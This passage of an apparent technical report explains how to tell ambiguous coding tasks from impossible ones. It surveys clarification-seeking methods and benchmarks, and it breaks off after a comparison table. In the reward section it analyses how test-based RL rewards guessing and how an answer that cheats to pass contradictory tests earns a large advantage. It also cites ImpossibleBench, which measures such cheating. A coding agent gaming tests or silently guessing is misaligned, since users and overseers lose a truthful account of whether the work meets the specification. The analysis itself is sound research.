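# Distinguishing ambiguous coding specifications from impossible ones

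## What makes a coding task ambiguous and what makes it impossible

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project. Its specification is everything that defines what the agent should build: the written description, the tests the agent can see, the existing code, and any instruction about which of these prevails when they disagree. A specification can fail because it is ambiguous, meaning several different programs would be acceptable, or because it is impossible, meaning no program would be.

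A request for a function that removes duplicates from a list while keeping the order is ambiguous. For the input [1,2,2,3], one programmer would return [1,2,3], keeping one copy of each value, and another would return [1,3], dropping every value that occurs more than once. The wording permits both readings, or precise interpretations of the specification. If the project also has a test that expects [3,2,1] for the same list, the task becomes impossible, because neither reading produces that output. Given only the request, an agent should ask which reading the user meant, or choose one and say so. If the test is there too, the agent should report that no program can satisfy both the request and the test. The usual way of training coding agents gives them little reason to raise either problem with the user.

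### Tests as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. It starts from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that developers proposed to real projects, each linked to an issue describing the bug or the wanted feature. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. It then checks that the tests fail on the project without the fix and pass with it. The agent gets the description and the old code, and the script's pass or fail result on its patch is the reward.

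Because the tests must fail on the unrepaired project, an agent that leaves the code unchanged scores zero. An agent that stops to ask a question or explains that the task cannot be done therefore gets the same score as one that writes a wrong program.

Suppose the grading tests for the duplicates task require [1,2,3], and the agent thinks that reading is 60 percent likely to be correct. Writing the program has an expected reward of 0.6, and asking has an expected reward of 0. Even at 5 percent, writing has a higher expected reward than asking. A program that passes earns 1 whether the agent searched the project and followed how neighbouring functions treat repeated values or picked a reading at random. Searching does raise the average reward, because it makes a pass more likely. Telling the user that there was a choice to make earns nothing, because the tests check only the program.

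*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain why language models make things up. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and none for a blank. A model that always guesses scores higher on such an exam than an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also attributes unwarranted guessing partly to evaluations that count only accuracy. The argument depends only on the scoring rule, so it is not limited to factual questions, which are the main examples in this work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks from real GitHub issues, among the evaluations that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

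How the reward turns into learning depends on the algorithm. A common one is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

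GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, of an answer. If two answers out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, the passing answers get an advantage of about +1.73 each, and the other six get about −0.58 each. A good clarifying question that fails the tests therefore gets the same −0.58 as a program that crashes.

On an impossible task, all honest attempts fail. If every attempt in a group is honest, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that this happens for any prompt where all or none of the samples succeed. (A separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version may still act.) Training then neither encourages nor discourages an honest report. But if one answer in a group of eight cheats to pass the tests, it receives an advantage of about +2.65,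 and the seven others, including any honest reports, receive about −0.38 each.

### Ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction in requirements engineering

Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a system should do, had terms for defective specifications long before language models existed. The recommended practice of IEEE (1998), a professional body for engineers, calls a specification unambiguous if every requirement in it has only one interpretation. To be complete, a specification must contain all significant requirements, define its terms, and state how the software responds to every class of input that can occur, including invalid input. It is consistent if no subset of its requirements conflicts.

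IEEE gives several examples of conflicting requirements. In one, a requirement makes all lights green and another makes them blue. In a second, one requirement has the program add two inputs and another has it multiply them. In a third, one requirement calls a request for user input a "prompt" and another calls it a "cue". No program can satisfy both requirements about the lights, but the third conflict disappears once the reader sees that "prompt" and "cue" mean the same thing. For an agent deciding whether to give up on a task, this difference matters more than the fact that both examples are called conflicts.

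Current usage is slightly looser. Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, treats unambiguity, completeness and consistency as matters of degree, and defines a "requirements conflict" as either requirements that no system can satisfy together or a disagreement between stakeholders about a requirement. Such disagreements often lead to contradictory requirements, but an agent sees only the written specification, so "contradictory" here means only that no system can satisfy the requirements together.

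Researchers who study code generation have adopted these categories, mostly to build benchmarks. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) starts with a request for the volume of a triangular prism. Dropping the word "triangular" makes the request incomplete. Describing the prism as a three-sided form stretched across a distance makes it ambiguous. The contradictory version combines a demand for code with one for a textual formula, and the model tested returned both. Labeling that version contradictory assumes that one answer may not contain both.

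### Counting the behaviours that remain

A stricter test is to count the behaviours that the requirements, taken together, still allow. A program's behaviour is its output for each input it may receive, plus anything else the requirements mention, such as speed. The test counts behaviours rather than programs because a good specification, in IEEE's phrase, "limits the range of valid designs" without choosing one. One function might remove duplicates with a loop and another with a lookup table, but if they always return the same lists, the user has no reason to care which is used.

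Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call a task description underspecified when it has more than one feasible interpretation. Each interpretation is a program, and two programs count as the same interpretation if they give the same output on every test input. Their leading example is a benchmark task to find the maximum of a list of mixed types. The maximum could mean the largest integer, the largest number of any kind, or, if strings count, the last item in alphabetical order. The developers' tests require the largest integer.

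We can extend the idea to impossible tasks by pooling into one set the behaviours that each reasonable reading of the specification allows. A reading is reasonable if a competent programmer could believe the user meant it, and it allows a behaviour if that behaviour satisfies every requirement under that reading.

- If the pool is empty, so that no reading has any behaviour left, the requirements are contradictory and the task is impossible.
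- If it holds exactly one behaviour, the task is determined.
- If it holds several, the task is underspecified.

A task can be underspecified because its wording is ambiguous or because it is incomplete, and the duplicates task is both. The phrase "remove duplicates" is ambiguous because it could mean keeping one copy or keeping none. If it means keeping one, the request is incomplete because it doesn't say which copy to keep. The choice doesn't affect the result for [1,2,2,3], but for [2,1,2], keeping the first copy gives [2,1] and keeping the last gives [1,2]. The request alone therefore allows at least three behaviours, and visible tests change that number as follows.

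| Specification | Behaviours that remain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | keep first copy; keep last copy; drop every repeated value | underspecified |
| With a test that expects [1,2,3] | keep first copy; keep last copy | underspecified |
| With a test that expects [1,3] | drop every repeated value | determined |
| With a test that expects [3,2,1] | none | impossible |
| With tests that expect [1,2,3] and [1,3] | none | impossible |

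All the tests in the table use the input [1,2,2,3]. The last row is impossible under any description, since no function can return two different lists for the same input. Whether the row above it is impossible depends on the description, because [3,2,1] is the correct output for a function that removes duplicates and reverses the list.

The word "reasonable" matters because an ingenious reader could take "keeping the order" to mean some descending order the user had in mind, and [3,2,1] would fit. If readings like that counted, hardly any specification would be contradictory. Differences that the user would not care about also have to be left out. The request doesn't specify whether the integer 1 and the decimal 1.0 are duplicates, or what to do if the input is not a list, so if every difference counted, nearly every task would be underspecified.

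### When an apparent contradiction selects a reading

The third row of the table is the one an agent is most likely to misjudge. Most programmers take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value. An agent that writes this function and sees it return [1,2,3] where the test expects [1,3] may conclude that the test is wrong. But the test conflicts only with the agent's reading. The other reading, which removes every value that appears more than once, is the only one that satisfies both the description and the test, so the agent can infer from the failing test that it should use that reading. Reporting a conflict or asking a question would be a mistake here.

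Wu and Fard (2024) ran into the same effect when they built *HumanEvalComm*, a benchmark of short programming problems that they edited by hand so that a model ought to ask clarifying questions. They found this surprisingly hard to achieve with ambiguity alone. Shortening "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" may leave nothing to ask, because the examples or the function's signature can still imply the direction. They resorted to adding a wrong alternative to the text, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

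One of the published examples, labelled both inconsistent and ambiguous, is neither when read on its own. The original problem asks for a function that adds 1 to each element of a list. The edited version asks for elements "incremented by a number" and shows [1,2,3] becoming [3,4,5]. Its second, longer example also raises every element by exactly 2. These examples contradict the original problem, but the model sees only the edited version, where they are consistent with the text and supply the missing number. Only one behaviour fits, so the right response is to write the function that adds 2. Anyone who builds such tasks should label them by counting the behaviours that fit the final text, not by the edits that went into it.

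### Which part of the specification prevails

Whether a coding task is impossible depends on whether all its requirements are binding, and often some are more binding than others. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks by altering tests in two ways. The one-off kind changes a single expected value, so that a test requiring `f(2) == 4` now requires `f(2) == 5`, contradicting the description. The conflicting kind keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions also vary. Under the loosest prompt, the agent must implement the description and pass all the tests, which no program can do. Another prompt adds that a correct implementation is more important than passing flawed tests. This makes the one-off task solvable, because the agent can follow the description, let the altered test fail, and explain why. Under the strictest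 prompt, the agent must stop when it finds such a flaw and identify it.

Ranking the description and the tests by authority does not always leave exactly one behaviour. In the duplicates task with the test that expects [3,2,1], putting the description first brings back the three original behaviours, so the impossible task becomes an underspecified one. Putting the test first means abandoning "keeping the order", but reversing the shortened list and sorting it from high to low both yield [3,2,1], so the agent still does not know which the user wants. When two tests clash with each other, putting tests above the description does not resolve the conflict. Putting the description first resolves it in the `f(2)` example, where the description fixes the answer as 4, but not in the case of [1,2,3] against [1,3], because the description fits both.

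*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), whose system tries to prove such conflicts formally, treats the description as the authoritative statement of what the user wants. It uses the existing code as context for interpreting the description but assumes that the code may be wrong and that the tests may contain accidental or planted errors. This resembles IEEE's older rule that a specification which disagrees with a higher-level document is "not correct", a different fault from internal inconsistency. Giving the description priority is a sensible default for repairing a bug, where the current code is assumed to be partly wrong. The code can still help decide between two readings of the description. If a helper elsewhere in the project already keeps the first copy of each repeated value, that is fair evidence about what the user expects of the new function. In other projects, the tests are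 more authoritative than the description, because the team has agreed on the tests and someone typed the description in a hurry.

Even under a fixed order, a corrupted test does not always create a contradiction. Of the 349 altered tasks that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 51 had a corrupted test about behaviour that the description never mentions, so nothing in the description can show that the test is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham think their system should answer "inconclusive" on these tasks. On the count of behaviours, the corrupted test only narrows an open choice. The original developer would consider that narrowing wrong, but it doesn't contradict anything the agent can read.

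Richter and Papadakis class contradictory descriptions as a form of underspecification, arguing that inconsistent requirements force a choice between resolutions, each with its own interpretation. This describes well what developers do in practice, and it works if someone has the authority to decide which requirement to drop. But dropping a requirement is different from interpreting it. An agent that treats a contradiction as an ambiguity will follow one requirement and deliver a program that violates another the user wrote down. This report therefore keeps contradictions in a separate category until the specification or the user makes clear which requirement to drop.

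Tests that the agent cannot see have no place in this order because they are not part of the specification, even though they decide the reward. If the only test that expects [1,3] is hidden, the task is underspecified for the agent even though the grader accepts only one answer. Such mismatches arise easily in tasks taken from GitHub, where, as the Qwen Team notes, the true intent may depend on offline discussions and project conventions that are missing from the written instruction.

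### Missing prerequisites and tasks that are merely hard

Requirements can be consistent with each other and still be impossible to meet. Suppose the user wants the duplicates function to read its lists from a database table that nobody created, or to call a version of a library that does not exist. Requirements engineers would call this infeasible. Glinz defines feasibility as the degree to which a requirement can be implemented under existing constraints. Someone can fix the problem by supplying the missing prerequisite, whereas resolving a contradiction means withdrawing a requirement or giving one priority over another.

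Missing information can make a task either underspecified or impossible. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose instructions pointed to private Slack discussions that the agent could not open. If the discussion held only a preference, such as which copy of a repeated value to keep, the task is underspecified, because an agent could ask for the preference or assume one. If it held the data format of an outside system that the program has to match, an assumption would not be enough, and no agent without access could complete the task as specified.

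Difficulty, unlike ambiguity and impossibility, depends on the agent as well as the task. A task is too hard for an agent when some program satisfies the specification but the agent fails to find it. A stronger agent, or the same one with more time, may succeed. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal, whether the task is too hard or impossible. A person looking only at pass rates can't distinguish the two cases either. When the Qwen Team ran one of its models repeatedly on a collection of GitHub tasks, defective tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often. Persistent failure is therefore some evidence of a defect, but a model can also fail persistently on many sound tasks.

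A known solution is better evidence. If the original developers' fix passes all the tests, the tests cannot contradict one another, and nothing the program needed was missing on the machine where it ran. The Qwen pipeline makes this check. Passing doesn't show that the description agrees with the tests, because the fix might pass them while doing something the description forbids, so the team uses a separate language-model agent to judge whether the two agree. An agent in the middle of a task has no developers' fix to consult. If it has tried ten approaches and failed, it can honestly report ten failures, but to claim that the task is impossible, it needs to name a specific conflict or a specific thing that is missing.

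### Four responses

A determined task calls for a program that solves it. An underspecified one allows two responses. The agent can ask the user a clarifying question, one whose answer would change the program ("Should a value that occurs twice appear once in the result, or not at all?"). Or it can work from a stated assumption, choosing an interpretation and telling the user which one it chose ("I kept the first copy of each repeated value"). Richter and Papadakis describe human developers doing much the same when a task is unclear, by asking, exploring alternatives or committing to one interpretation. An agent that commits to an interpretation without telling the user may produce identical code, and may even be right, but the user has no cue to check a decision that was theirs to make.

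The fitting response to an impossible task is a conflict report, a statement that the task cannot be done as specified that names the conflicting requirements or whatever is missing. "The tests are broken" is too vague to act on. It is more useful to report that the test expects [3,2,1] for the input [1,2,2,3], that the description requires the original order, and that every reading of "remove duplicates" leaves 1 ahead of 3. The user can check each part in a minute and decide which requirement to change.

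## Checking whether the specification leaves a real choice open

Before an agent asks a question or states an assumption, it has to find out whether there is a choice to make. A person can list the remaining behaviours of the duplicates task by hand, but nobody can list every reasonable reading of a long description, so researchers estimate how many there are. Asking the model in one extra prompt whether the text is unclear takes the least compute. Sampling several programs and comparing their outputs takes more, writing programs for each answer to a particular question takes more still, and running a whole agent on the task several times takes the most.

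### Asking the model whether the text is unclear

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested the single prompt on their Orchid benchmark. They took 1,304 function-writing tasks from the HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench collections and had a language model rewrite each description four times, introducing a different kind of ambiguity each time: a word with two meanings, a sentence with two grammatical structures, a phrase with two senses, or a missing detail. One of the rewrites is nearly identical to the duplicates task and allows the same two readings.

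Five models then judged whether the original and rewritten descriptions were ambiguous. Precision, the share of flagged descriptions that were rewrites, stayed around 50 percent. Each comparison paired every rewrite with its clear original, so a model that flagged everything would also have scored 50 percent. Claude 3.5 came close to flagging everything. On the HumanEval+ tasks, it caught 97 percent of the rewrites with a double-meaning word at a precision of 50.8 percent, which implies that it also flagged about 94 percent of the clear originals. By the same calculation, GPT-4 flagged about 64 percent of the clear originals and DeepSeek-V3 about 63 percent. Some of these flags may be fair, because a description that a benchmark treats as clear can still leave a choice open, as the task about the maximum of a mixed list did. Even so, a flag from these models, all released in 2023 or 2024,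 was weak evidence that a description was ambiguous.

Correctly flagging a specification as ambiguous is also of limited use if the model cannot identify what is unclear, because it then cannot ask a specific question. On 164 tasks from BigCodeBench, Claude 3.5 recognised 98 percent of the grammatical ambiguities but pointed to the ambiguous words in only a quarter of them.

Models differ widely in how often they judge a description ambiguous. As a baseline for the method in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, rewrite it to fit the most likely reading. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, GPT-4o rewrote 83 percent of the descriptions and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote 37 percent. Rewriting slightly lowered the share of correct programs for all three models on both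 benchmarks tested.

A single confidence score combines doubt about what the user wants with doubt about whether the code is correct. An agent may be able to write either version of the duplicates function but be unsure which one the user wants. With a precisely defined scheduling problem, it may be sure what the user wants but unsure that its algorithm is right. Asking the user would help only in the first case.

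Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report their uncertainty about the request separately from their confidence in an action. Before each action, the agent rates the request 0 if it has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and gives its confidence in that action. If the request's rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

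Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, not on code, after removing details from half the requests, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of underspecified requests that led the agent to ask. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Both scores were higher than those of agents that reported a single confidence score, but an agent that asked about every request would have scored about 0.67. Individual models also varied a great deal. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48 percent of the underspecified household requests, with a precision of 94 percent, but on only 11 percent of the underspecified shopping requests.

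The extra reporting also slightly lowered average task success across all the benchmarks, to 27.0 percent from 28.6 percent for agents that gave only a confidence score. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was clear. Separate scores are a sensible way to record an agent's uncertainties, but they still depend on the model detecting the gap in the request.

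### Comparing the outputs of sampled programs

Another approach is to have the model write the program several times and check whether the versions behave differently. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for code. A language model first writes some test inputs, including edge cases. A mutation program then makes many variants of them, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. The model writes several programs from the description, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If any outputs differ, the system treats the description as ambiguous, shows the model the differing programs and has it write clarifying questions about their differences.

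For a request to sort a list, some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the question would be which order the user wants. In a trial with ten participants, asking such questions when programs differed raised the share of GPT-4's programs that passed the tests from 71 to 81 percent on a checked subset of MBPP.

SpecFix, the system that Jia and colleagues built, samples 20 programs and groups those that give identical outputs on every test input. It then measures how spread out the groups are with semantic entropy:

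semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of programs in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose 12 of the 20 programs for the duplicates task keep the first copy, 6 drop every repeated value and 2 keep the last copy. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. The entropy is zero if all 20 programs behave alike. ClarifyGPT's rule amounts to calling a description ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero.

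That rule cannot distinguish a different reading from a bug. If 19 programs keep the first copy and one crashes on an empty list, the entropy is about 0.20, the same as if the odd program had followed another sensible reading. Even when a task is perfectly clear, if each program has an independent 5 percent chance of a bug that shows on the test inputs, the chance that at least one program has such a bug is 23 percent for five programs and 64 percent for 20.

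In Orchid, Yang and colleagues generated five programs per description and counted the pairs that passed different sets of tests. With GPT-4, 14 percent of pairs disagreed on the original HumanEval+ descriptions and 28 percent on the ambiguous versions. Ambiguity increases disagreement on average, but programs for clear descriptions disagree so often that one conflicting pair is weak evidence that a particular description is ambiguous. With CodeLlama, a much weaker model, pairs disagreed slightly more often on the clear BigCodeBench descriptions than on the ambiguous ones.

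### When every sample follows the same reading

The opposite error occurs when a description allows several behaviours but the model always picks the same one. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. They sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B for versions of MBPP+ that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten samples per task, all the programs behaved identically on 50 to 73 percent of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. With 25 samples, they still did so on 24 to 62 percent.

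Collapse is harmless if the model settles on what the user wanted. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental when every sample is wrong. Detrimental collapse affected 23 to 55 percent of the altered MBPP+ tasks, compared with 10 to 16 percent of the originals. They also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only when its programs disagreed. It delivered a wrong program without asking a question on 23 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 32 percent of the incomplete ones. When it did ask, the question could still fail to address what was unclear in the task, because it came from differences among the model's own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists.

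More samples help, but at a steep price. If k samples all behave alike, the following formula says how large k must be to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the model produces a different behaviour with probability at most ε:

k = log δ ÷ log(1 − ε), rounded up

If ten samples all behave the same way, other behaviours could still have a combined probability of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 matching samples. Richter and Papadakis estimated that taking that many for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks would cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten per task. Extra samples also give bugs more chances to appear, which causes more false alarms on clear tasks. The bound also applies only to programs the model tends to write. If the model never considers dropping every repeated value, more samples won't reveal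 that the user might want that.

Visible examples can expose some of these cases with little effort. In one task that Jia and colleagues describe, a function must delete "repeating" connections from a graph. All 20 of the model's programs kept the first copy of each connection, so the entropy was zero. But the example in the description showed that every copy of a repeated connection should be deleted. As in the duplicates task with a test that expects [1,3], the description and example together allow only one behaviour, which none of the programs implemented.

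SpecFix catches such errors with a second measure, example consistency, which is the average share of visible examples that the sampled programs satisfy. It was zero in the graph task. The system then repairs a program until it passes the example and has the model edit the description slightly to match the repaired program. In this case, the model added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

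SpecFix changed about 24 percent of the descriptions it processed, and on those the share of correct programs rose by about a third. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing entropy alone raised the overall pass rate by 0.9 percent, improving example consistency alone raised it by 4.2 percent, and doing both raised it by 6.8 percent. An agent that samples programs should therefore run them on the visible examples before comparing them with each other, because a program that fails an example is not evidence of a behaviour that the specification allows.

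### Testing one question at a time

The system can find a reading that the model would not choose unprompted by telling the model which reading to implement. *ConTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with possible questions instead of a set of programs. A language model proposes questions over several rounds, and the system merges those that overlap. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers that fit the requirement and differ only on the point in question.

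Each question then has to pass three checks. It must concern behaviour that the program is required to have, and the requirement must not already answer it. To reject a question as already answered, the model has to cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. The third check runs code. The model writes three programs for answer A and three for answer B, along with at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers, and the system runs all six programs on those inputs. An output is stable for an answer if at least two of its three programs produce it. Writing o_A(x) and o_B(x) for the stable outputs on input x, the test for a question q is:

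Diff(q) = 1 if, for at least one shared input x, o_A(x) and o_B(x) both exist and o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x); otherwise Diff(q) = 0

The system keeps questions with a value of 1 and discards the rest. Asking for each answer makes the second reading appear even if the model would never have picked it. Requiring two matching programs protects against isolated bugs. With the earlier 5 percent chance of a bug per program, two or more of three programs are buggy less than 1 percent of the time, and they would also have to give the same wrong output.

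For example, a question about the duplicates task is whether a value that occurs twice should appear once in the result or not at all. Suppose two programs for "once" keep the first copy and the third keeps the last, while all three programs for "not at all" agree.

| Shared input | Outputs for "once" | Stable output for "once" | Stable output for "not at all" | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
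| [] | [], [], [] | [] | [] | no |
| [5] | [5], [5], [5] | [5] | [5] | no |
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] from all three | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | no |
| [1,2,2,3] | [1,2,3] from all three | [1,2,3] | [1,3] | yes |
| [4,4,4] | [4], [4], [4] | [4] | [] | yes |
| [2,1,2] | [2,1], [2,1], [1,2] | [2,1] | [1] | yes |
| [3,1,3,2,1] | [3,1,2], [3,1,2], [3,2,1] | [3,1,2] | [2] | yes |

The question is worth keeping, since even one difference in the outputs would have been enough. The system would discard a question about whether to use a loop or a lookup table, because both would produce the same outputs.

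Which copy to keep is also a real choice, but only the last two inputs reveal it. If every shared input had its repeated values side by side, keeping the first copy and keeping the last would give identical lists, and the system would wrongly drop the question. Fang and colleagues note that a failed check does not prove that two answers produce the same behaviour. A passed check also does not show that the user cares about the difference. Programs that treat 1 and 1.0 as duplicates behave differently from programs that don't, and only the model's judgement of relevance can stop it from asking about this when the user's lists contain only integers.

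The agent should also consult the visible tests when it checks whether the specification already answers a question. If the project has the test that expects [1,3], the agent should not ask the first question, even though the two possible answers still produce different outputs.

### Results on deliberately incomplete tasks

The evidence for ConTRA comes mainly from a benchmark whose team overlaps with ConTRA's. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems with hidden tests. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem without adding or rewording anything. For each deletion, they wrote one key question whose answer was the deleted text. They checked each other's work to confirm that the shortened text read naturally and that the remaining context did not reliably settle the missing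 point. This produced 419 underspecified tasks: 199 with one gap, 169 with two and 51 with three.

Deleting text does not always create a real choice. In one published example, a stack starts with 100 cards, and there are at most 100 operations, each adding a card or removing the top one. The annotators deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack always has at least one card, but that sentence was redundant because 100 cards cannot run out before the hundredth removal. The example's faulty program failed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the remaining text. In a second example, the annotators deleted a sample in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The remaining text still required the shortest palindrome beginning with the given string, which ruled out the model's answer, ABCCBA.

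Both specifications still allow only one behaviour. An agent that correctly asks nothing about them loses recall, because the benchmark records a missed question. Two examples are too few to estimate how many of the 419 tasks have this fault, but they are a reason to treat recall on the benchmark as a rough measure.

The ConTRA experiments added 80 fully specified tasks, on which any question lowers precision. Each method could ask up to five questions per task, and GPT-4o judged whether a question matched a key question. The table averages the results for four underlying models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini.

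| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting: the model decides whether to ask or write code | 41.61 | 19.28 | 25.30 |
| Ask-or-Assume: a second agent reviews that decision | 33.02 | 23.60 | 27.32 |
| ClarifyGPT: questions come from differing programs | 16.59 | 28.29 | 20.37 |
| ConTRA | 45.42 | 38.01 | 41.20 |

ConTRA had the highest F1 with every model, from 35 percent with GPT-5-mini to 50 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ClarifyGPT had low precision because many of its questions matched nothing that the annotators had removed, which is consistent with the problem with bugs. When GPT-5.5 was prompted directly to choose between asking and coding, 59 percent of its questions matched a key question, but it found only 15 percent of the key questions. The older models in the Orchid study had the opposite problem, flagging most texts as ambiguous when asked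 outright whether they were. The wording of the prompt and the age of the models may each explain part of this difference.

Fang and colleagues also tested ConTRA with GPT-5-mini, removing one part at a time. The full method had an F1 of 35.36 percent. Removing the final step, in which the model uses the user's earlier answers to pick the next question or stop, lowered F1 the most, to 26.69 percent. Removing the check for questions that the requirement already answers lowered it to 29.13 percent. F1 was 32.54 percent without the relevance check and 32.58 percent without the six programs.

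Running code helped, but less than rereading the requirement did. It raised precision from 28 to 36 percent but lowered recall from 39 to 35 percent, because it also removed some questions the annotators considered important. Builders of training tasks may accept this loss to be sure that a question changes the program. The loss may be less acceptable for an agent whose user would rather answer an extra question than receive the wrong program.

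Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 percent of final programs passed the tests under ConTRA, compared with 62.5 percent under direct prompting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3 and 56.1 percent. One likely reason is that the models already guess many of the deleted details correctly.

Checking every candidate question takes a lot of computation, so Fang and colleagues also tried a version that checks a question only when it is about to be asked. This avoided 66 to 96 percent of the checks. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models but fell from 50 to 36 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

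The same idea works after the agent has written its code. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a second model reviews the request and the changes without reading the agent's report. For an open choice, the add-on writes an alternative version of the code and a test that the current version should pass and the alternative should fail. On 40 tasks from real Python projects, 116 of the 262 decisions the add-on listed came only from this independent review, so an agent's own summary is an incomplete record of its choices.

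### Running a whole agent several times

In a real project, a detail missing from the description may be in a neighbouring file, and a check that reads only the description will count it as an open choice. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting agents attempt the entire task. The researchers start with tasks that agents can complete or at least make good progress on. A language model picks out pieces of information in the instructions and deletes one or two, and agents then try the altered task several times. For each attempt, the researchers record whether it succeeded and which checkpoints it passed. The pattern of passed and failed checkpoints is the attempt's final state. In the coding tasks, the checkpoints are tests that fail before the code is repaired and should pass afterwards.

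Pu and colleagues sort the altered tasks into four classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** no attempt succeeds.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeds, and the attempts end in different states.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeds and ends in the same state, so the agent reliably fills in the missing information.
- **New task:** no attempt succeeds and all end in the same state, because the altered instructions now describe a different but complete task.

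The last class overlaps with the first, so a language model judges whether the agents did what the altered instructions asked. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has made no mistake. The original grader will still fail it, so a training task built this way would penalize the agent for following its instructions. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace and one of the three sources of tasks, yielded 233 candidates: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The finished benchmark has 285 altered tasks, including 100 made from the GitHub repairs in SWE-Bench Pro.

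These classes describe what happened to particular agents, and they only loosely match the count of behaviours. A benign task may still be underspecified if the agent keeps correctly guessing what the grader wants. A stronger agent might find a detail in the project that a weaker one missed, which would make an outcome-critical task benign. An agent that guesses correctly 30 percent of the time will, by chance, fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. Two programs can also fail the same tests for different reasons and end in the same recorded state.

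An outcome-critical task with zero successes may be missing either a preference or a prerequisite, so this result does not show which response the task calls for. Sorting tasks this way also requires the original grader, so it can help people who build tasks but cannot guide an agent in the middle of one.

### Disagreement over contradictory requirements

All of these procedures look for signs that a specification leaves more than one behaviour open, but contradictory requirements can produce the same signs. If the duplicates task includes a test that expects [3,2,1] for [1,2,2,3], some sampled programs will follow the description and return [1,2,3] or [1,3], and others will reverse the list to pass the test. Their outputs differ, so ClarifyGPT's rule classifies the specification as ambiguous. ConTRA's check can fail in the same way. A model writes two answers that are supposed to fit the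 requirement, but comparing outputs does not test whether the answers fit it. "Once" and "not at all" still lead to different programs, so the check keeps the question. Answering "once" brings the agent no closer to a program that satisfies both the description and the test.

The amount of disagreement does not help tell ambiguous tasks from contradictory ones either. In experiments by Richter and Papadakis, ten samples disagreed on 35 to 43 percent of the contradictory MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model, and on 27 to 50 percent of the ambiguous ones. In their simulated conversations, questions based on differing programs raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate from 36 to 51 percent on the ambiguous tasks, but only from 11 to 14 percent on the contradictory ones. To tell an ambiguity from a contradiction when sampled programs disagree, the agent still has to check whether any of them satisfies every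 requirement.

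## Checking whether the requirements contradict each other

Each sampled program can satisfy all the requirements of an ambiguous specification under the interpretation it implements, but every program breaks at least one requirement if the requirements contradict each other.

The table checks three programs for the duplicates task on the input [1,2,2,3], against the description and against two possible visible tests.

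| Program | Output | Removes duplicates | Keeps the order | Passes a test expecting [1,3] | Passes a test expecting [3,2,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | [1,2,3] | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drop every repeated value | [1,3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Keep the first copy, then reverse the list | [3,2,1] | yes | no | no | yes |

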